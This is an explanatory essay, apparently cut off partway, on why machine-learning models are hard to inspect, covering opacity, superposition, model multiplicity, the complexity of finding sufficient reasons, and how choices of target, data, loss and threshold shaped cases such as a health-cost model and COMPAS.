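# Machine-learning systems as black boxes: why they are hard to inspect, how their design shapes what they find, and how they can be examined

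## What a trained model is and what makes it a black box

Machine learning makes computer programs from examples. In ordinary programming, a person writes the steps, such as refusing a loan if the applicant has missed three payments. In machine learning, a person collects records of past applicants and decides what the program should predict about them. An automatic procedure then adjusts a set of numbers until the predictions fit the records. The resulting program is called a model. Banks use models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on very large ones. People often call these models black boxes because nobody wrote the rules they follow, so there is no written rule to look up. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can observe, but whose process for turning one into the other is hidden or too hard to understand.

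The term "black box" is older than machine learning. It grew out of wartime radar research, and in the 1950s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby generalized it using an imaginary sealed device. An experimenter flips the device's switches, notes what its dials do, and learns to predict its behavior without seeing the mechanism. Unlike Ashby's experimenter, anyone who has a machine-learning model on a computer can open it and print every number inside, but this may help very little. To see why, one has to know what the numbers are.

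### From examples to a decision

An example is one row of a table. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives a table of houses, with the number of bedrooms, the number of bathrooms and the age of each house, and its price in the last column. The first three columns are input variables. The price is the target, the quantity that the model has to predict. (Practitioners often call input variables "features", but they use the same word for patterns that a network discovers during training, which are a different thing.)

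The simplest models multiply each input by a number, add up the products and add a constant. If the three multipliers are −2.5, −1.2 and 1.4 and the constant is 7, then inputs of 4, −10 and 5 give 7 − 10 + 12 + 7 = 16. A person chooses the model's form, and training adjusts the numbers in it. These numbers, which here are the multipliers (also called weights) and the constant, are the model's parameters.

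Training needs a loss, which is a penalty that grows as predictions move away from the recorded answers. Suppose the answers for five examples are 7, 5, 8, 4 and 9, and the model predicts 6, 4, 11, 6 and 8. Adding up the sizes of the errors gives a loss of 8. Adding up their squares gives 16, and 9 of that comes from the third example. Developers don't write the model's rule themselves, but they shape it by choosing the loss. A developer who chooses squares will tend to get a model that makes fewer large errors but more small ones.

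Models are usually trained by gradient descent, which runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the loss. It then calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch. A model can reach a low loss by fitting chance patterns in its training examples that new cases won't share, so developers keep some examples back as test data and judge the model by its predictions on those.

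For a yes-or-no question, the model commonly gives a score between 0 and 1, which is turned into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. Google's glossary notes that a person chooses this threshold, not the training process. In its example, a patient has a score of 0.95 for a disease. The system reports the disease when the threshold is 0.94, but no longer does so a year later, when the threshold is 0.97.

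### A model that anyone can read

Consider a model for approving loans that has only two inputs, each of them yes or no.

| Steady income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 |
| yes | no | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 |

These four rows describe the model's behaviour completely. With a threshold of 0.6, the bank lends only to people who have both income and savings, while lowering it to 0.45 also admits people with income alone. A steady income adds 0.3 to the score of an applicant without savings and 0.5 to the score of an applicant with savings, so the effect of income cannot be given as a single number. For the same reason, a plain weighted sum cannot reproduce the table. To match the first three rows, it needs a constant of 0.2 and weights of 0.3 for income and 0.2 for savings, which give an applicant with both a score of 0.7 instead of the table's 0.9.

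Now suppose the bank asks thirty yes-or-no questions. Each question doubles the number of rows in the table, so thirty questions produce 2³⁰ rows, or about 1.07 billion. Reading one row a second without stopping would take 34 years. Real inputs are also seldom yes or no, and an income can take thousands of values. A computer running the model can produce any row on request, but nobody can take in the whole table. If the model is a weighted sum of the thirty inputs, a person can instead read its thirty-one parameters, which describe it completely. Models called black boxes because of their complexity have no such short description, or none that anyone has found.

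### Neural networks and language models

A neural network builds a complicated rule from many small weighted sums. Each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of several numbers and passes it through a fixed curve. In an example from Google, a neuron receives 2, −1 and 3, with weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The sum is −2.0, which the curve converts to about 0.12, and the result goes on to the next layer of neurons. This result is an activation, which is a number or list of numbers that a network computes internally while it processes one input. Unlike parameters, which are fixed once training is over, activations change with every applicant.

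Without the curve, a network of any size would fail on the four-row table above, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. With the curve, three neurons are enough. The simplest curve in common use leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the first neuron can pass income along and the second can pass savings along. The third adds the two and subtracts 1, so its activation is 1 for an applicant who has both and 0 for everybody else. The output is 0.2, plus 0.3 times the first activation, 0.2 times the second and 0.2 times the third, which gives exactly the four scores in the table. The third neuron represents "has both", which is not one of the inputs. A property like this that a network comes to represent through training is a learned feature. With a weight for every connection and a constant for every neuron,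 this toy network already has thirteen parameters for a table of four rows.

In practice, a model learns its features during training, and people discover what they are afterwards, if at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers may detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

A language model is a network of this kind trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network turns each token of a text into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these lists, and a mechanism called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for others. The network computes a probability for every token that could come next from the final activations. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building a reply to the user's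 request, or prompt, one token at a time. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then adjust the same parameters in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or mathematical answers that a program can check. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

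### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

Opacity, the property of being a black box to someone, has more than one cause, and the causes call for different remedies. Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, looked at systems that sort and rank people and things, such as credit scoring, fraud detection and search engines, and separated three forms. One is secrecy, where a company or a state deliberately keeps the workings to itself. Another is what Burrell calls technical illiteracy: the workings may be open to view, but the person looking has not learned to read them. The last form comes from the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to operate, and it can defeat specialists too. (The technical reasons for it belong to the next section.)

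The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that somebody owns and keeps secret. Some models are both. Rudin leaves out Burrell's middle form, which depends on what a particular reader knows, because her test is whether any human could understand the model. That seems a fair standard for judging a model, but it is less useful to a loan applicant who can learn no more from a page of weights than from a secret model.

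If a model is complicated but public, Rudin notes, an investigator at least knows which variables it uses and what form it has, and can try to analyse its parts. If it is simple but secret, an outsider may not even be able to run test cases on it. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She and her colleagues have evidence that COMPAS is secret but not complicated, though its secrecy makes this hard to confirm. Rudin also sees a motive for owners of secret models to make them more complicated than the task requires, since competitors can easily reconstruct a model that uses only a few variables.

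Some companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Others keep the parameters private and let customers only send inputs and receive outputs. If the bank published the thirteen parameters of the toy network, anyone who knows how a neuron works could recover the four-row table in a few minutes, and an applicant who doesn't could ask someone who does. Publishing the billions of parameters of a language model also removes the obstacle of secrecy, but the other two remain. Expert help can make up for a reader's lack of technical knowledge, but even experts cannot read the numbers as an account of what the model does.

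A model can be opaque even to its developers, who have full access to it and as much training as anyone. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, observes that developers are often the first to call for further explanation, whether to show that a system does what it should or to repair it when it does not. Publishing a model's parameters may also leave other parts of the system secret. Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box* lists three parts that a developer can hide: the learning algorithm, the training data and the finished model. A company can release the model and keep the data secret. Even when all three are public, which some people call a glass box, researchers still describe parts of the system as black boxes.

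Publishing a model is still useful because it lets outsiders run the model on any input and record its activations. Most methods for studying the inside of a network depend on that access, though access alone does not explain how the model works.

### Different people, different questions

Zednik argues that "understanding the model" can mean several things, and starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to explaining it. Opacity in this sense is always relative to a person, and a system may stop being opaque to someone who learns more or gets better tools. Even when Humphreys says that a person cannot possibly know something, he means that practical limits such as time, money and computing power prevent it.

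Which elements are relevant depends on what the person has to do. Zednik uses the example of a system that estimates the risk of a loan, and sorts people's questions about it with a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr devised for explaining vision. The bank teller who types in the application asks what the system does, meaning which inputs it takes and what it outputs. If the system expects a date of birth with the year first and the teller enters the day first, the output is worthless, and knowing about the system's neurons would not have helped. The employee who makes the decision receives a risk value of 0.794 and needs to know that this stands for a high risk. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused, and a useful answer would include facts about the applicant's life, such as a low income. Zednik classes both the employee's and the applicant's questions as why-questions,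 because answering them means relating the system's numbers to things in the world. This requires examining the world the model learned from more than the inside of the model.

The developer asks how the system works, because changing what it does requires knowing the steps between input and output, including any categories the model has formed. Zednik imagines a network that combines several details of an applicant's history into something close to "foolhardy", though no column in the bank's records has that name, and raises the estimated risk accordingly. The question of where the computation takes place mostly concerns hardware engineers, but it can matter to an applicant whose data the bank sends to a computer under another country's laws.

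In the loan case, the teller, the decision-maker and the applicant can each fail for lack of knowledge, and each needs different knowledge. This is evidence against the view, which Zednik attributes to some philosophers, that opacity keeps only developers from doing their job. The neat assignment of questions to people is harder to accept, because examiners, such as regulators looking for discrimination, seem to need to ask both why and how. Zednik first gives them the question why, and adds the question how in his conclusion. If the bank deletes place of birth from the inputs, a network may still infer it from address and other details, as a learned feature that nobody asked for. A regulator who wants to know whether it has done so may have to examine the same intermediate steps as the developer.

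## Why a model's parameters do not explain its behaviour

A regulator who obtains the bank's network can ask why it refused a certain applicant, and how training on the bank's records produced these parameters rather than others. Philosophers of machine learning distinguish these two questions. A model has inference-opacity if experts who inspect it cannot say, in general, why a given input leads to a given output. It has training-opacity if they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. Doctors can justify a diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a shadow on the scan or by citing earlier patients with the same symptoms.

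### Which property makes a model opaque?

Neural networks differ from simpler models in several ways, and different writers have attributed their opacity to different ones. One test from the philosophy of science is to take a model that people can read, add a single property, and see whether anyone can still read it. If nobody can, that property is enough to cause opacity by itself. Removing properties from a network would work less well, because a network with two causes of opacity stays opaque after losing one. The readable models used in this test are a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, and a small naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each clue occurs in each category and combines the results as if the clues were independent.

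| Property added | Can experts still explain an output? | Can they still explain the parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | no | yes |
| Continuity: quantities that vary smoothly | yes | yes |
| Nonlinearity: more than weighted sums | yes | yes |
| Instrumentality: internal quantities to which nobody gave a meaning | yes | yes |
| Incrementality: training in batches whose order matters | yes | no |

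A decision tree with a million nested questions is too complex for anyone to follow, and so is a large naive Bayes classifier. If the classifier labels a short film review as favourable, we can explain that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but we cannot explain the result this way when thousands of words contribute to it. Each parameter is still easy to explain, because it is a proportion that anyone could work out by counting in the training data.

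Continuity does not make a small tree that asks for a person's height and age hard to understand. Nonlinearity is familiar from income tax, where the rate changes at a threshold, and two such rules in a row are still manageable. Suppose that if a number is above 30, the first rule triples it and adds 4, and that if the result is above 15, the second rule multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. A starting number x stays as it is up to 15, becomes 4x + 3 between 15 and 30, and becomes 12x + 19 above 30. Instrumentality is routine in physics, where people calculate mass from volume and density, then use it to calculate momentum. An intermediate quantity becomes hard to grasp when it combines a great many inputs, which is again a matter of size.

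Incremental training affects only the history of a model's parameters. Each batch of data adjusts the values left by earlier batches, so the result can depend on the order of the batches, which developers seldom record. This is true even of a network with two parameters, though some incremental methods for growing decision trees guarantee the same tree whatever order the examples arrive in. The training history does not affect how readable the finished network is. If a network's random starting values happened to match the trained ones, it would be exactly as easy or hard to read without having seen any data.

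The test's weak point is that it tries properties one at a time, while size and nonlinearity together seem to create a difficulty that neither creates alone. In a network, the effect of one input may depend on all the others, whereas a patient reader can go through even a long weighted sum term by term. Defenders of the test say that long chains of nonlinear steps are hard to follow because of their length, but that doesn't explain why a long sum can still be followed.

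The same analysis leads to a bold conjecture, that no small model is inference-opaque. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives some reason to doubt it. One family of these networks has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC fully explained a network with 10 parameters, including its error rate of about 1 in 13,000, and believes that it more or less understands one with 32. It has not managed this for one with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. By following the connections, ARC worked out roughly what five of that network's sixteen neurons compute, but most of the others are more densely connected. Other researchers have since described the roles of more neurons.

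But ARC's standard is severe. It counts a network as fully understood only when someone can deduce its accuracy from its parameters, and every surprising fact about the parameters that has to be checked along the way counts against the deduction. An expert might fall well short of that and still be able to say why the network chose a certain position. ARC's account of the difficulty is more informative than the failure itself. It explained the 10-parameter network by dividing the possible inputs into regions in which the network behaves like a simple weighted sum, and checking each one. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking them all soon becomes infeasible.

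The definitions are also open to question because they do not say how long the experts may spend inspecting a system. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of system: those that analysts understand but the people affected do not, those that analysts do not understand either, and those that analysts could not possibly understand. A large network that experts do not understand at first might belong to either of the last two groups, and its size is not enough to determine which.

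### More learned features than neurons

Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things. If each neuron stood for one thing, investigators could label them one at a time, and a network's size would be less of an obstacle. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer's dimensions are the separate numbers it uses to hold information, one for each neuron.

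Suppose a layer of two neurons has to hold three learned features: that a text is in French, that it mentions a dog, and that it contains a date. The two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 from the centre, 120 degrees from the other two, and an active feature moves the point along its arrow. The next layer reads a feature by taking a weighted sum of the two activations, which measures how far the point lies in the direction of that feature's arrow. It then applies a rectifier, the curve that the toy loan network used to turn negative numbers into zero.

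| Active features | Readings for French, dog, date | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dog | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French, dog and date | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only French is active, the readings for the other two features are −0.5, because their arrows point partly the opposite way, and the rectifier removes this error. When two features are active, each cancels half of the other. When all three are equally active, the point is at the centre, where it would also be for a text with none of them, so no method of reading could tell the two cases apart.

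If the French arrow lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activation is 1 for French, −0.5 for a dog and −0.5 for a date. The second neuron's activation is 0 for French, about 0.87 for a dog and about −0.87 for a date. The first neuron responds to all three, so an investigator who watches only that neuron cannot tell from a value of −0.5 whether the text has a dog or a date in it. The layer represents dogs as a direction that involves both neurons, so the parameters attached to either neuron mix several features together.

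Sharing a neuron between features works well because most features are absent most of the time. In the simplest case Shi and colleagues analyse, one feature pushes a neuron to 1 and another pushes it to −1. The next layer reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second, so it makes an error only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of texts, both occur together in one text in 10,000, and the average squared error, summed over the two features, is 0.0002. Storing one feature perfectly and treating the other as always absent gives an error of 0.01, fifty times as large. Sharing gives the lower error whenever each feature occurs less than half the time.

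Without the rectifier, weighted sums can recover only half of the variation in each of these two features, however rare the features are. A similar gap appears at larger scale. If at most k features are active at once, reading them all with weighted sums takes a number of neurons that grows roughly with the square of k, whereas searching for the sparsest combination of features can recover them with a number roughly proportional to k.

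Small networks learn such arrangements through training. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained networks to compress many features into a few numbers and then restore them, and found the features arranged in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) recounts that the rarer the features are, the more of them share each dimension. The triangle keeps the total squared overlap between its three arrows as small as possible. For d arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different arrows, counting each pair in both directions, add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For three arrows in a plane this minimum is 1.5, which the triangle reaches with six squared overlaps of 0.25 each.

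The researchers who built these toy networks warned that it was very unclear which results carried over to real ones. They had assumed that features occur independently, which is false for ordinary text, where words and topics tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to store which words occur in texts from the internet. Features that often appear together ended up in directions where they reinforced each other, so the overlap helped rather than hindered reading them.

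A neuron that responds to several things does not by itself prove superposition. A network can represent two features with two neurons, using perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features do not overlap and a rotation would separate them. In a toy network, researchers can distinguish this case from superposition because they chose the features. In a trained language model, they know neither the features nor the directions and have to estimate both, for instance with the sparse autoencoders described in a later section.

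### Equally accurate models that work differently

Networks with different parameters can behave identically. A layer of ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, all of which give the same output for every input if each neuron keeps its connections. Doubling the weights and bias going into a neuron with a rectifier and halving the weights coming out of it also leaves the output unchanged. A large weight therefore does not by itself show that something is important.

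Other differences do change how a model works, but the available data do not reveal them. Suppose every past applicant had either both a salary and a payroll account or neither. One model gives each applicant a score of 0.2, plus 0.6 for a salary. A second adds the 0.6 for a payroll account instead, and a third adds 0.3 for each. Each past applicant gets the same score from all three models, and from any other model that starts at 0.2 and has two weights that add up to 0.6, such as 5.6 and −5. The records therefore provide no grounds for calling either the salary or the account the reason for a high score.

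In this example, the random starting weights determine which model training produces. The two inputs have the same value in every record, so gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount and the difference between the weights stays constant. If they start at 0.5 and −0.1, training raises both by 0.1 and ends with the model that uses only the salary. If the starting values are swapped, it ends with the model that uses only the account. If both start at 0.1, it ends with 0.3 for each. For an applicant who has a salary but no payroll account, the three models give 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. With a threshold of 0.6, only the first model approves the loan.

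This is model multiplicity, in which many models predict equally well but work differently. All the models in a chosen class that reach a chosen level of accuracy make up the Rashomon set. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 borrowed it from Akira Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of one event. The size of the set depends on the data, the class of models and how much accuracy one is willing to give up. In the example above, more records of the same kind will not shrink the set, but records in which salary and account do not vary together will.

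The best-known demonstration with neural networks is the 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier fifty times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other random choices. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images but differed much more on degraded ones, such as pixelated pictures. The team found similar differences among medical models when it tested them on eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data, or compared their accuracy across skin types. It called a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

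Those models are old by now, and the size of the differences may not carry over to current systems. The reasoning does not depend on the generation of the model, though, since a test cannot separate models that agree on every example in it. Fifty copies are also only a sample of a Rashomon set. Xin, Zhong and colleagues later went further for a much simpler class: in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), they gave a method for listing every tree in the set. Nobody can do the same for a large neural network. (What a developer can do with the freedom to choose among equally accurate models is the subject of a later section.)

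### How hard it is to find a short reason

Suppose the bank has settled on one model, and an applicant wants only a short, correct reason for one decision. One exact form of such an answer is a sufficient reason, which is a set of inputs whose values fix the output whatever the other inputs are. If the bank's formula is "guarantor, or both income and savings", an applicant who has all three gets the loan. Having a guarantor is a sufficient reason, because changing the other two answers makes no difference. Having both income and savings is another, though neither is enough alone. One decision by one model can thus have several sufficient reasons, and people usually prefer the smallest because it is the easiest to understand.

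Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how much computation it takes to find the smallest set of input values that guarantees a model's decision, for different kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. For a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, this takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. The method ranks the inputs by how strongly each supports the decision and keeps the strongest until the rest cannot overturn it. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 5 and all four inputs are yes, the input with weight 4 is not enough alone, but adding the input with weight 3 guarantees a total of at least 7.

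Deciding whether a model's decision has a sufficient reason with at most a given number of inputs is NP-complete even for decision trees. The same holds for the decision diagrams that Barceló and colleagues studied, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proof that the answer is yes can be checked quickly, as a completed sudoku can, even if it was slow to find. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

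Multilayer networks are harder still, because even checking a proposed reason is hard. If a model has thirty binary inputs and the reason fixes the values of three, the other twenty-seven can take about 134 million combinations of values, and one combination that changes the answer refutes the reason. In a tree, one can follow the branches that remain open and see whether they all end in the same answer, but no comparable shortcut is known that works for every network. Finding the smallest reason is complete for a class of problems called Σ₂ᵖ. Such problems are thought to remain hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question in one step.

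These results suggest that size is not the only thing that makes a model opaque. A person cannot take in a weighted sum with a million inputs, but a computer can quickly find the smallest set of input values that guarantees any given decision. Which models are easiest to explain also depends on the question. Finding the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision takes polynomial time for perceptrons and decision diagrams but is NP-complete for multilayer networks. Counting the ways to fill in the missing answers that would lead to approval is easy for decision diagrams, but as hard for perceptrons as for multilayer networks.

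These hardness results concern the worst case. They mean that no fast method works for every model in the class as models grow, assuming that the standard beliefs about complexity classes are right. A particular network may still be easy to analyse, and a rough method may usually find a reason that is short enough. The results also do not measure how readable a model is to people. In a small decision tree, the answers along the path from top to bottom give a sufficient reason, and the only difficulty is making sure that no shorter one exists. Barceló and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they suggest looking for measures that are less tied to the worst case.

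Finding a nearly smallest reason is also hard in theory. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extended the hardness results to networks with continuous inputs and to approximate answers. In one case it covers, the output only has to stay the same when the remaining inputs take one fixed set of reference values. Checking a reason is then trivial, but finding the smallest is still NP-complete. For a network with n inputs, it is even NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, to guarantee a reason within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero. Naming all the inputs already comes within a factor of n of any smallest reason that contains at least one input, so it is hard to guarantee a result even barely better than no selection at all.

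Bassan, Eliav and Gur respond by training networks to give, with each prediction, a set of inputs meant to be a sufficient reason for it. Added terms in the loss penalise large sets and predictions that change when the inputs outside the set change. The researchers report shorter or more faithful reasons than existing methods produce, with much less computation and comparable accuracy. However, the training penalties do not prove that each set is sufficient, and the method produces a new network rather than explaining the decisions of one already in use.

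Questions about a model's overall behaviour can be easier than questions about a single decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, allow a reason to hold with a certain probability instead of always. The four-row loan table from the previous section shows why single decisions can still be difficult. With a threshold of 0.6, that bank lends only to people with both income and savings, so it refuses an applicant who has income but no savings. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common and no input is fixed, a randomly chosen applicant gets the same decision with probability 0.75. If income is fixed at yes, the probability falls to 0.5, so adding a fact has made the reason weaker. When a reason has to hold with probability at least 0.7, fixing income alone fails but fixing nothing passes, so a search that drops one input at a time can stop too early.

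Averaged over all applicants, the probability is 0.625 with nothing fixed, 0.75 with income fixed at each applicant's own value, and 1 with both inputs fixed. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that, for any model, this average never falls when another input is fixed. One can therefore start with all the inputs fixed, drop them one at a time as long as the average stays high enough, and be sure that the final set contains no smaller set that would do. If the probabilities are calculated from a fixed collection of records, this procedure takes polynomial time even for neural networks, while the same task for a single decision remains NP-hard. The set it finds need not be the smallest possible, and it may differ for other records. Still, a regulator can get a guaranteed answer about which inputs a bank's network relies on in general, while an applicant who asks about one refusal may not.

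## How the choice of target and data decides what a model extracts

Before training begins, people choose what a model has to predict, which records it learns from and how to judge it. These choices determine much of its behaviour, and the people who make them can state them in plain words. Together they make up the pipeline, the whole process from a question to a reported result.

### From a question to a target

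A bank wants to know whether applicants are creditworthy, and a university wants to know which students are in danger of dropping out. Training a model requires recorded answers, but what people care about is seldom recorded directly. Designers therefore pick a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares the proxy with the quantity it replaces for eight systems, including these four.

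| System | What its users want to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart (loans) | creditworthiness | repayment or future salary |
| Navigate (universities) | dropping out | varies: enrolment until next autumn, graduation within four years, or graduation at any time |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | child maltreatment | foster care or several referrals within two years |
| COMPAS (courts) | risk before trial | re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court |

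Suppose a student takes a year off and graduates after five years. The student counts as a success if the target is graduation at any time, but as a failure if the target is graduation within four years. A model trained on the four-year target will tend to rate similar students as high risks. A model may predict either target very well, so the university cannot determine which target it should have chosen by testing how well a model predicts the one it was trained on.

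### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial models to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these models in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Wang and colleagues identify it as Optum's ImpactPro. The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year.

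The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and target, which outsiders seldom get, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. They found that a given score predicted almost the same cost for both groups, but that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital selected patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

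Cost reflects the care patients receive, which can differ from the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore rate Black patients as healthier than equally ill White patients. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, because the bias came from using cost as the target.

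To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is an ideal, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a working model would have to predict. The team also trained three new models that differed only in their targets. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

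| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected, though the model then found fewer of the most expensive patients. Human review raised the share much less. Doctors could consider anyone above the 55th percentile for the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

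The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers kept the inputs and training process but changed the target to one that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the disparity, though it comes from a joint trial and not from hospitals using the revised model.

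The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) use the case to argue that designers should draw a causal model, a diagram of which quantities affect which, including unrecorded ones such as access to care. They add that many diagrams can fit the same data, so designers also need experiments and expert knowledge to choose among them.

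### Choosing the examples

After choosing a target, designers must decide which cases to include. A bank only knows whether people repaid if it lent them money. Suppose it used to lend to people without savings only if they had a guarantor, and 95% of these borrowers repaid, the same share as among borrowers with savings. A model trained on these loans without data on guarantors will predict the same repayment rate for people with and without savings. If the bank then drops its old rule and relies on the model, it will start lending to people with neither savings nor a guarantor, although its records include no such borrowers.

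A model trained on data from one place can also make poor predictions in another. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A score that corresponds to high risk in the training data corresponds to much lower risk in these places, so courts that follow it detain too many people.

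Sometimes the recorded answers a model learns from are earlier human judgements. A college could train a model on its admissions officers' past decisions or on students' first-year grades. The first model imitates the officers, more consistently than they judge themselves, but keeps their prejudices. Wang and colleagues give a medical example. If experts miss an early sign of disease and label the scans healthy, a model trained on their labels learns to do the same. It could learn the sign from labels that record who later fell ill. But outcome data has gaps too, since the college has no grades for the applicants it rejected.

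### Loss and threshold

Even with the target and examples fixed, the choice of loss function can change who gets help. Suppose a programme gives its ten places to the patients with the highest predicted costs, and the model cannot distinguish between patients within each of two groups of ten. In group A, nine patients cost $1,000 each and one costs $51,000. In group B, all ten cost $3,000 each. A model trained to minimise squared errors predicts each group's mean, $6,000 for A and $3,000 for B, so group A gets the places. A model trained to minimise absolute errors predicts each group's median, $1,000 for A and $3,000 for B, so group B gets them.

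The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, missing an ill person does 9 units, and a person is ill with probability p. The expected harm is 1 − p if the person is flagged and 9p if not, so flagging is better when p is above 0.1. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied instead set its thresholds by rank, so about 3% of patients qualified automatically, however ill the patients were overall.

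### How the measure of success picks the winner

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people have a condition. A test flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). It flags 90 ill people and 990 healthy ones, so only about 8% of the people it flags are ill. A second system flags nobody and is 99% accurate, because it is right about the 9,900 healthy people. A third, more cautious system flags 50 ill people and 50 healthy ones.

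| | Test | Flags nobody | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Share of those flagged who are ill | 8% | none flagged | 50% |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms | 1,080 | 900 | 500 |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms | 1,990 | 10,000 | 5,050 |

A developer can truthfully report any of these figures, but which system looks best depends on the measure. A system that does nothing ties for the highest accuracy. The test has the highest sensitivity of the systems compared, though a system that flagged everybody would score higher still. The last two rows include both kinds of mistake, and the best system depends on how they are weighted. The test beats the cautious system only when a miss is more than 23.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Results also depend on the population. If 1,000 of the 10,000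 people had the condition, the same test would flag 900 ill people and 900 healthy ones, so half of those flagged would be ill.

Measures of fairness can conflict in the same way. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts a dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial discrimination because its error rates differed between groups. The manufacturer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score meant the same risk in every group.

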